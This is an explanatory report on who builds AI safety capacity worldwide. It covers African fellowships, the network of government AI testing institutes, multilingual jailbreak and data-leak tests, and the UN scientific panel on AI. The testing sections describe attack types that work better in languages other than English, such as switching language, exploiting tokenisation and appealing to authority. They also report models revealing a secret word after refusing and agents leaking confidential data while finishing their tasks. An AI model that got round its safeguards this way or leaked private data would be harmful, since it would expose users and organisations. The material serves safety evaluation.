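Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal for donations by organisers in Cape Town, puts the cost of one fellow for three months in early 2026 at about $20,500. The stipend takes 46% (about $9,400), accommodation 10%, travel 5% and computing power only 2% (about $410). The true cost of computing was probably higher, because the cloud company Lambda provided time on its chips, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful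 Close*. Even so, supporting people seems to cost far more than computing in this kind of research.

More than 1,000 people applied when the organisers had money for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15. Some applicants came from Oxford and Stanford, so the number doesn't measure African interest, but the programme clearly had plenty of candidates.

The field as a whole does not lack money. By rough estimates, Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the total from the main private funders, excluding governments and AI companies. Its share may fall to a little over half in 2026 as other donors expand. A full group of 15 fellows in Cape Town would cost about $308,000, less than a tenth of 1% of what Coefficient gave in 2025. Because Coefficient provides so much of the funding, its view of what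 counts as AI safety and who can do it matters a great deal.

Visa barriers are harder to overcome with money. Michigan State University runs a programme on AI for African scholars that includes a stay on its American campus, but new visa restrictions mean five of them have to take part entirely online. Remote participants can hear the lectures but miss the conversations in which people plan joint projects. The Cape Town organisers gave restrictive visa rules elsewhere as one reason to hold their fellowship in South Africa.

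Researchers anywhere can study the inner workings of an open-weight model if they have enough computing power. Outsiders can usually pay to query a closed model, but they can't study its inner workings, and the developer decides who may test it before release. International tests have relied heavily on open-weight models, which usually lag behind the best closed ones.

### A network with ten members

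Governments have pooled some of their testing capacity in the network of AI safety institutes they launched in 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four are outside the West, but only Kenya is in the Global South. China, India and all Latin American countries are not members.

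The members renamed the network at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety" and describes the work more exactly, since the members mostly develop and compare tests.

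The United States has a strong position in the network. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of the efforts of its AI centre, CAISI, and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The network's first guidance on good testing practice, completed in July 2026, built on a NIST document. Smaller members also contributed, including France, whose institute published advice on what to test when time, money and expertise are short. The advice, which is probably more useful in Kenya than in the United Kingdom, recommends that testers first work out which decision the results will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

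### Two models in ten languages

The network's joint tests give members practical work to do. One of them, carried out by early 2025, asked whether AI models are as safe in other languages as they are in English. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credited Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom with leading it. The full account, by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, names only Singapore as leader. The work went as follows:

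1. The institutes collected 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, and 148 concerned privacy. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. A Japanese research institute had written 48 of the prompts, and the rest came from Meta and MLCommons, an industry consortium.
2. People and translation software put the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages got only part of the set.
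3. Singapore ran the tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Japan repeated the Japanese test and Australia the Mandarin one, with slightly different computing arrangements.
4. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then made the same two judgements, and their verdict prevailed.
5. The institutes wrote up the languages they had annotated. Kenya covered Kiswahili and South Korea covered Korean, while Canada covered Cantonese and Telugu.

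On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15 points. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half. The Korean team found 127 jailbreak prompts that had produced genuinely different results in Korean and English, of which 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. Both models, however, handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages.

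The AI judge was a bigger problem than the average scores suggest. Japanese annotators read 400 of one model's answers and found 81 unacceptable, of which the judge had caught 41. A developer who relied on the judge alone would have reported a failure rate of about 10% when the real rate was about 20%. For the other model, the judge caught 11 of 30 unacceptable answers. It most often missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

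Kenya's annotators found errors that someone who didn't read Kiswahili would have missed. One answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge recorded that the model hadn't refused. In another case, a model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. The models also answered some Kiswahili questions entirely in English or just repeated the question. Overall, though, the judge and the annotators disagreed on at most 5% of the Kiswahili answers, compared with 18.9% of the Japanese ones.

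In Telugu, a South Indian language, the main difficulty was nonsensical answers. The annotator marked many answers as harmless because they were unrelated to the question, so a model could look safe when it had only failed to understand. The same model might become more dangerous if it understood Telugu better. One prompt asked how to run a fake advertising campaign using a spokesperson's likeness without permission. Both models refused the English version, but one of them responded to the Telugu version by listing the steps in English. The judge accepted that answer because it ended with a short discussion of ethics.

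The Telugu results depend on one native speaker working for the Canadian institute, who corrected machine translations. Some of the prompts had already been translated once, from Japanese into English. India, where most Telugu speakers live, isn't in the network, so nobody there had a formal part in the test. The Cantonese test had a similar problem. The Canadian team judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016, so a prompt about copying *The Waste Land*, meant as a test of piracy, was harmless.

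Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative because they scored only one run in each language and had few annotators. They describe the exercise as a step towards testing frontier models, but neither of the two models they tested was a frontier model. The findings have still reached the companies that could act on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, cites the exercise as evidence that safety training can be less effective outside English.

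Kenya's role has also grown. Kenyans had previously checked answers, but in the network's next joint test, on AI agents, Kenya and France contributed new tasks and tools, according to UK AISI. Helping to write the tasks gives Kenya some influence over what the network tests for. Africa also probably had one person among the 115 contributors to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus. Stephanie Kasaon, the only one of them who might have been African, appears on the multilingual test's contributor list in what looks like the Kenyan group.

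### Fourteen countries, three hours

Singapore has also organised tests with countries outside the network. In January 2026 it brought together teams from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to attack chatbots and other AI applications and make them leak protected data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) puts the number of participants at more than 80, though its acknowledgements name only 68. The teams came from China, India, Japan, South Korea and ten South-East Asian countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which have no seat on the International AI Safety Report's panel and no signatory on the Dialogues' first four statements.

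Participants had three hours to attempt seven challenges in English and the same seven in a language of their own country. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated how often each type succeeded.

| Type of attack | Success in English | Average success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting differences between languages | 48% | 59% |
| Exploiting how a system breaks up text | 22% | 53% |
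| Appealing to authority or social custom | 38% | 26% |
| Reframing the task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concluded that most kinds of attack worked better in regional languages than in English. Its table supports this, but the gap is very large for only one type and almost zero for another, and appeals to authority or custom worked better in English. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warned that safeguards which look robust in English "can quietly fail" in other languages. The results support that warning, but they don't show that safeguards always fail in other languages.

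The Vietnamese team's experience is better evidence for the value of local expertise than the averages are. The team found a weakness in the Vietnamese applications so quickly that it finished the easy challenges within 30 minutes. The same approach didn't work nearly as well on applications in other languages, including Malay, so a developer can't test in Vietnamese and assume the result holds across South-East Asia. Each language needs its own testers, which is expensive in a region with hundreds of languages.

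In a Cambodian example, an application refused a request in English but revealed its password in Khmer. The wording may have mattered as much as the language, because IMDA acknowledges that the Khmer request was phrased differently and more subtly.

Singapore set the subject and rules of the 2026 contest, while the partner institutes each chose five people and checked the translations. Participants had to be proficient in English as well as their regional language, which excluded experts who don't speak English, although the contest was about other languages. The previous challenge, in 2024, tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. The 2026 contest used only two, both open-weight, Google's Gemma 3 and a Singaporean version of it, so its results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

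### The same tasks in Singapore and Seoul

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents leak private data when nobody is attacking them. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes each wrote six tasks covering ordinary office work, such as welcoming new employees, issuing refunds and booking flights. In one task, an agent had to send a meeting summary to a business partner without mentioning that the agent's company was thinking of suing that partner. Each institute then built its own testing system and ran all 12 tasks ten times on three models.

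No model got everything right. In every one of Singapore's runs of a task about a late delivery, two of the models gave the customer all the required help but also mishandled confidential information. They would have received full marks on a test that checked only whether they had helped the customer.

Testing by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes shows why a second institute is worth having, though it didn't compare languages. On Singapore's six tasks, the best-performing model completed 58% of runs correctly and safely in Singapore's system but only 35% in South Korea's, even though the tasks, model and scoring criteria were the same. If either institute had worked alone, readers couldn't have known how much its figure depended on the setup. The tests also reflect local knowledge. One Korean task checks whether an agent passes on a customer's resident registration number, an identifier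 that a tester in California would have little reason to think of.

### Kenya, South Africa and India

Government institutes need trained people, and a few small organisations outside the West are trying to supply them. The ILINA Program in Kenya gives recent African graduates a seminar followed by supervised research on AI and other global catastrophic risks. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it sought donations to pay each fellow $12,000, about what similar programmes elsewhere pay. The money goes through BERI, an American charity. ILINA's work includes essays for Brookings and the Canadian think tank CIGI on why countries in the Global South should care about highly capable AI.

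AI Safety South Africa ran the Cape Town fellowship with the University of Cape Town and two foreign partners. The organization had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from one of the Dialogues' main donors, helped pay for the fellowship.

Other groups are much smaller. AI Safety East Africa taught 40 people from six countries, and 22 finished the course. Its volunteers said in Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* that they lacked the means to develop their students' most promising projects. In Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal*, the group's founder asked for about $11,000, roughly half the cost of one Cape Town fellow, to run a five-week course and three months of mentoring.

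Digital Futures Lab in India focuses more on how people already use AI. It is preparing a Global South AI Safety Report on behalf of a network of Global South organisations, and hopes to publish it before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. Kalika Bali, an Indian specialist in language technology, and Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist, chair the project. According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), the report will classify harms that arise where people build, use and maintain AI systems, and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short. It could fill some of the gaps that the International AI Safety Report left when it narrowed its scope. How well it does so will depend on whether its writers have new evidence, which costs much more to produce than a review of existing research.

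### Who chooses the questions

Nearly all the money described above comes from abroad, and some of it is tied to particular research topics. The Cape Town fellows worked on topics "in line with" the research objectives of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which provided funding and mentors. A fellow could choose something else under a "wildcard track" if a donor agreed to pay for it. One of the programme's stated goals was to shape the African AI safety research agenda, but the fellows had limited freedom to do that within it.

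ILINA's priorities are also close to those of Western funders. The list of priorities in the ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* begins with any idea from a collection by Markus Anderljung, a Western researcher on AI governance. It also includes the question of how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk, rather than the more open question of how concerned they should be. A more distinctive item is how those governments can influence AI development elsewhere, which few people in London or San Francisco have much reason to work on.

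This doesn't show that donors dictated the list, since ILINA's staff may have found the arguments about catastrophic risk convincing, as many Chinese scientists have. But a Kenyan graduate who wanted to study biased lending software would probably find it easier to get a place if she changed her subject.

Funders outside the usual AI safety donors have their own interests. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa has had funding from the Gates Foundation for work on AI and development, and from Meta for a study of AI in Africa, which Meta has commercial reasons to want. The centre also published research based on thousands of hours of interviews with South Africans about their attitudes to AI, which a foreign laboratory would have struggled to do. China may become another source of support. Ethiopia, for example, is a founding member of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization,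 according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

The terms of a grant probably matter more than the donor's nationality. Open Philanthropy's money for AI Safety South Africa was general support, which it could spend on whatever it thought most important. The British grant was for research on the science of testing. A group that relies on one grant after another usually can't turn down a project it dislikes. Having several funders and some general support makes that possible.

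### Training people who then leave

Programmes that train Africans in AI safety often count departures as successes. ILINA tells donors that it has helped people to "join top fellowships and work at leading AI governance organizations". In another appeal, the director of AI Safety South Africa mentions one person who became a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation in London, and another who joined MATS, an American research programme. Neither appeal includes the number of people who stayed in Africa or came back.

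Where a good researcher lives hardly matters to a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe, but it matters a lot to a Kenyan ministry that needs someone to test a model in Kiswahili next month. The donor and the ministry can therefore disagree about whether the same fellowship worked.

People who leave may still contribute at home. Cecil Abungu, ILINA's coordinator, studied law in Nairobi and then at Harvard, and is a doctoral student at Cambridge (LawAI, *Cecil Abungu*). He still runs a programme that trains people in Kenya. Gathoni Ireri, an ILINA researcher, also works for the University of Cape Town (Tech Policy Press, *Gathoni Ireri*), so some of the movement is within Africa. The Cape Town organisers report growing demand for AI safety researchers at three South African universities, which would give graduates a reason to stay.

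Whether fellows keep working on AI safety in Africa probably depends on whether they can find jobs after the training. Suppose a donor has $246,000, enough to train 12 fellows at Cape Town prices. If there are no jobs, most of the 12 will have to move abroad or change fields. The donor could instead train six fellows and use the other $123,000 to pay three of them $41,000 each for a year's work. That would train half as many people, but would probably leave more people working on AI safety in Africa a year later.

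## The United Nations scientific panel: wider membership and its costs

In August 2025 the UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI for all 193 member states. A researcher in Kampala or Dakar can apply to join directly, without first being chosen by a donor, a summit host or a minister. Eight of the panel's 40 members are African, compared with three of the 32 people on the International AI Safety Report's panel. The UN panel's members are also responsible for its text, while the Report's panellists only comment on the Report.

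### One applicant in 65

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't join. Governments may nominate people, but their nominations get only "due consideration", whereas nomination is the only way onto the Report's panel.

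Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so. An earlier draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure.

According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in about five weeks, so roughly one in 65 succeeded. The selection criteria were expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. Many applicants must have met these criteria, so the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had a lot of discretion. The General Assembly then voted on his list as a whole.

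The Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but the United States insisted on a vote on the appointments in February 2026. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States, which called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, Newsday reported.

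Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his ties to state institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The United States objected to the panel itself, but two members are US nationals, and at least eight hold posts at American universities.

### Passports and employers

The UN measures regional balance by nationality. This table also counts members by institution, using the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* and the same definition of a Western institution as before.

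| UN regional group | Members | At Western institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 13 |
| Total | 40 | 22 |

A few of the table's classifications are debatable. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde heads a company whose location her biography doesn't give. The table lists neither as Western. Tegawendé Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso but is a professor in Luxembourg, so he is listed as Western.

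Of the panel's 40 members, 25 are nationals of non-Western countries, but a narrow majority work at Western institutions. Only two of the eight African members, Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Kampala, clearly have their main post at an African university.

The UN panel's members are still a far broader group than the Report's writers, which is the comparison that matters most. In 2026, one of the Report's 33 writers, not counting the chair, worked at a non-Western institution, compared with at least 16 of the UN panel's 40 members. The UN panel's members also hold 37 nationalities, and 16 of those countries, including seven in Africa, have no seat on the Report's own panel.

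At least five members of the UN panel have also worked on the Report: Yoshua Bengio as its chair, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, Hoda Heidari as a writer, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, has held the UN's seat on the Report's panel. But the two Chinese members of the UN panel, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, aren't among the six people who recur at the Dialogues, and nobody from Concordia AI is a member. The UN therefore has a link to Chinese science that doesn't depend on the same small group.

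### From strangers to a report in four months

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio now has a leading role in all four of the international efforts, but on this panel the members elected him and he has no stated right to overrule them.

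The members split into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after the first meeting. Ressa said the writing took about six weeks. By comparison, the second full edition of the Report took about a year.

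Gill's office, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, handled coordination, fundraising and communications for the panel. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University helped to draft and edit the text, and they answered to the panel on its content so that the UN wouldn't control what the text said.

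The process for approving the text is much less clear. The panel says it had full discretion over the content, which represents "a broad consensus among its members", and it doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. The disclaimer also calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a slip for "unanimous". It doesn't explain how many members had to agree to a sentence or what happened when too few did.

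### What the panel found

The preliminary report mainly warns that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Officials face what it calls an evidence dilemma, because by the time they have good evidence of a harm, it may be too late to prevent it. Developers know the most about their own systems, and outsiders mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

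Much of this would be familiar to readers of the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites. The larger difference is that the panel gives a prominent place to market concentration and the global divide in AI, two subjects that lost their sections in the Report's 2026 edition. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, or about 12% of the total. The panel argues that the divide is also about who can influence how AI develops. A country that depends on foreign models may have access to AI but little control over its safeguards.

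The panel also looks at whom the remedies would hurt. It notes that developers of open-weight models can do almost nothing about misuse after release. But such models let a country keep sensitive data at home, and a foreign company can't withdraw them. A clinic in Kampala would lose these advantages under a ban on open-weight models.

The panel reports mixed evidence on jobs. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel concludes that the same technology can produce different results under different institutions. If so, findings from rich countries may be a poor guide to how AI will affect jobs in Nigeria or Peru.

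Evidence from those countries is scarce, and a more varied panel can't fix that by itself. The panel acknowledges that research on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings. Its members can notice gaps and give more weight to neglected studies, but the panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, which doesn't include studies that nobody has had the money to do.

When Ressa presented the report in Geneva, she gave an example of what such research can find. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

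### A forum that can't edit the text

Ressa and Bengio were speaking at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 July. The same resolution created the panel and this annual meeting, which receives the panel's work. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the meeting as a "non-negotiating format" in which participants exchange views and review the evidence but don't draft treaties. Governments could therefore praise or criticize the report in Geneva but had no vote on its wording.

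That may change slightly at the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, when the panel presents its next annual report. The meeting's co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Governments still won't be able to alter the panel's findings, but they will be able to decide which ones to build on.

### Rules that governments didn't write

The founding resolution is less than four pages long, and its critics think it leaves out too much. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for vague ones, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The panel's leaders therefore have to invent its rules on drafting, review and decisions, then enforce them on their colleagues. In the UN's bodies on climate change and biodiversity,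 a plenary of member states sets such rules.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before he joined the think tank, reports that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a bigger part in nominating experts. He says countries of the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence. His account comes from one side of the talks, but it suggests that a government with few well-known AI scientists may gain more from a say over the panel than from another open call.

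The negotiators considered other designs. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes a March 2025 draft with an advisory committee of 40 people and a separate committee of 20 experts. The final resolution creates a single panel and gives no intergovernmental body authority over it.

Governments agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four panel members work mainly for large American ones: Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. They know things about AI that a university researcher may not, but their employers have an interest in what the panel concludes. Guterres nonetheless told the Geneva meeting that the members were independent of "any government, any company, any institution".

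Oweke also says that member states preferred to draw on several agencies for the secretariat rather than put Gill's office in charge, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. His office does coordinate the secretariat, but other agencies contribute to it, which looks like a compromise at best.

### Interests, donors and disagreements

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a sharper critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They say they have no evidence of capture, but object that readers have no way to check. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Members have to disclose their interests to the UN, but the report contains no individual declarations.

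They would like the panel to publish an itemised declaration of interests for each member, as the European Medicines Agency does. By their account, members of the climate panel disclose their interests confidentially to a committee. There is good reason to require more of the AI panel, because climate scientists seldom work for oil companies, while some of the best-informed AI researchers work for the companies the panel has to assess.

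The critics and their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclose connections that would, if anything, give them a reason to be lenient toward the panel. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it, and Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Tucker and colleagues are also unhappy with how the panel treated disagreement. The panel says its mandate is to document both consensus and dispute, but they found mostly a smooth consensus. Ressa had offered an explanation in Geneva two days earlier. "We fought," she said, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence to be included. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on", rather than the full extent of the panel's concern.

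Her account doesn't quite fit the disclaimer, which allows members to reject individual points. It also partly confirms the criticism. If members left out a claim because they couldn't agree on it, an official in Brasília can't tell whether they thought it was false, thought it was unproven or never discussed it. The official would learn more from a short list of disputed claims, with the reasons on each side.

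Tucker and colleagues are less convincing on the choice of subjects. They say the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth, which mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. The report's findings do begin with AI's capabilities and the difficulty of testing them. But the summary's account of risk starts with child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and harm to mental health, and the seven working groups include one on human rights, one on the economy, and one on culture and child safety. Still, the panel hasn't explained how it ranked its topics, so the request for an explanation is still reasonable.

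Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's text. The UN's list of questions and answers, written before their critique, addresses this fairly well. The UN says that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. The resolution doesn't give governments the power to filter the text either. On conflicts of interest, the UN says only that members must disclose them, which doesn't help a reader who wants to see the disclosures.

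On the day of the vote, Britain's representative urged members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures. The July report describes its process in a few sentences and does not include such procedures.

### One sentence, four procedures

The rules matter most when someone objects to the wording of a draft. For example, a draft might say that once an open-weight model is public, its developer can do "almost nothing" to prevent misuse, and a government whose companies release such models might want to replace that phrase with "less than before".

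Under the Report's procedures, the chair decides whether to change the sentence, and governments cannot force him to, however many object. If he keeps "almost nothing", the government's nominee can only ask for a printed dissent.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, scientists write the chapters of the long reports and remain responsible for them. Governments approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, so a single government can block a phrase such as "almost nothing" until the others agree to soften or drop it. The stronger wording can stay in the chapter, but far fewer ministers will read it.

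The Oxford Martin proposal, by Morse and colleagues, falls in between. If all 40 states on its elected council voted, a government that wanted to change a sentence would need 27 votes, a two-thirds majority, and 14 states could block the change. The government could add a footnote on its own. But the council would also have to approve the whole report, by two-thirds if it couldn't reach consensus, so 14 states that lost a dispute over one sentence could still block the report.

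The UN chose none of these. The panel's 40 members settle the text among themselves, and a government that disagrees with it can only complain afterwards or hope that a member shares its view.

| Procedure | Who can change the sentence | What one government can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Comment, then print a dissent |
| Climate panel's summary | Governments, by consensus | Block the sentence |
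| Oxford Martin proposal | 27 of 40 states | Add a footnote |
| UN panel on AI | The members, by an unpublished rule | Nothing formal |

Line-by-line approval makes the summary harder for governments to dismiss later, because they have accepted every sentence. But it would also give a veto to the United States, which voted against the panel's membership. The Oxford proposal handles a lone objector better, but it requires seats for the leading AI countries, which would give them more influence over the text than they have now.

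The Oxford proposal would also bar current employees of companies and governments from the main expert committee, which would exclude at least six of the UN panel's members, including Neznamov and the four from large American companies. But it suggests the British AI safety institute as vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks, which would have given the people behind the Report a formal place in the UN's process too.

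### What the climate panel's authors suggest

The climate panel has spent decades trying to recruit more widely. By its own figures, people from developing countries and economies in transition made up 37% of authors for its fifth assessment, 44% for the sixth and about half for the seventh, which is under way.

Their influence seems to have grown less than their numbers. In a 2016 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Esteve Corbera and colleagues traced the careers of the authors who assessed ways to cut emissions for the fifth report. American and British institutions had trained a large share of these authors, and a small group who often published together was at the centre of the network. Corbera and colleagues concluded that recruiting from more countries may widen the range of viewpoints less than people expect.

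This bears on the UN's AI panel, where seven members with non-Western nationalities work at Western institutions and others trained at them. However, the study measured training and co-authorship, not what members said in drafting meetings. A scientist trained at a Western institution can still press for examples from other regions. The preliminary report does include one about mobile-money fraud in East Africa, but the drafts are unpublished, so it is unclear whether the African members were responsible for it.

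### Breadth, speed and independence

The UN panel produced a report in four months with members from every region and no government veto, so a body can be broad, quick and independent at once. The climate panel is also broad, but its assessments take six or seven years, more because of several rounds of review and government approval than because of its breadth. The Report is fast and no government can rewrite it, but its writers come from very few places.

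The UN panel's speed had other drawbacks. Its forty members had never worked together and most had full-time jobs, so they had little time for outside review. In the report, the panel promises wider consultation only after publication. It also published before it had any public rules for handling disagreement. These problems are avoidable. Publishing members' interests and a short note on disputed findings would take almost no time from the writing, and the panel could do both before its next annual report.

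Funding is a harder problem. The resolution instructed the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions. As a result, the panel, which warns about concentrated power, depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling donations so that no donor funds a particular output. That would reduce each donor's influence, but the panel would still need rich donors to keep giving.

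The conflict between independence and political support is probably unavoidable. Governments are more likely to act on a text they helped settle, which is partly why the developing countries' negotiators wanted a larger role. But any rule that let Kenya correct a careless sentence about Africa would also let a government with a large AI industry weaken an accurate one about its companies. Letting governments attach signed comments, but not change the text, would give Kenya most of what it needs at much less risk.
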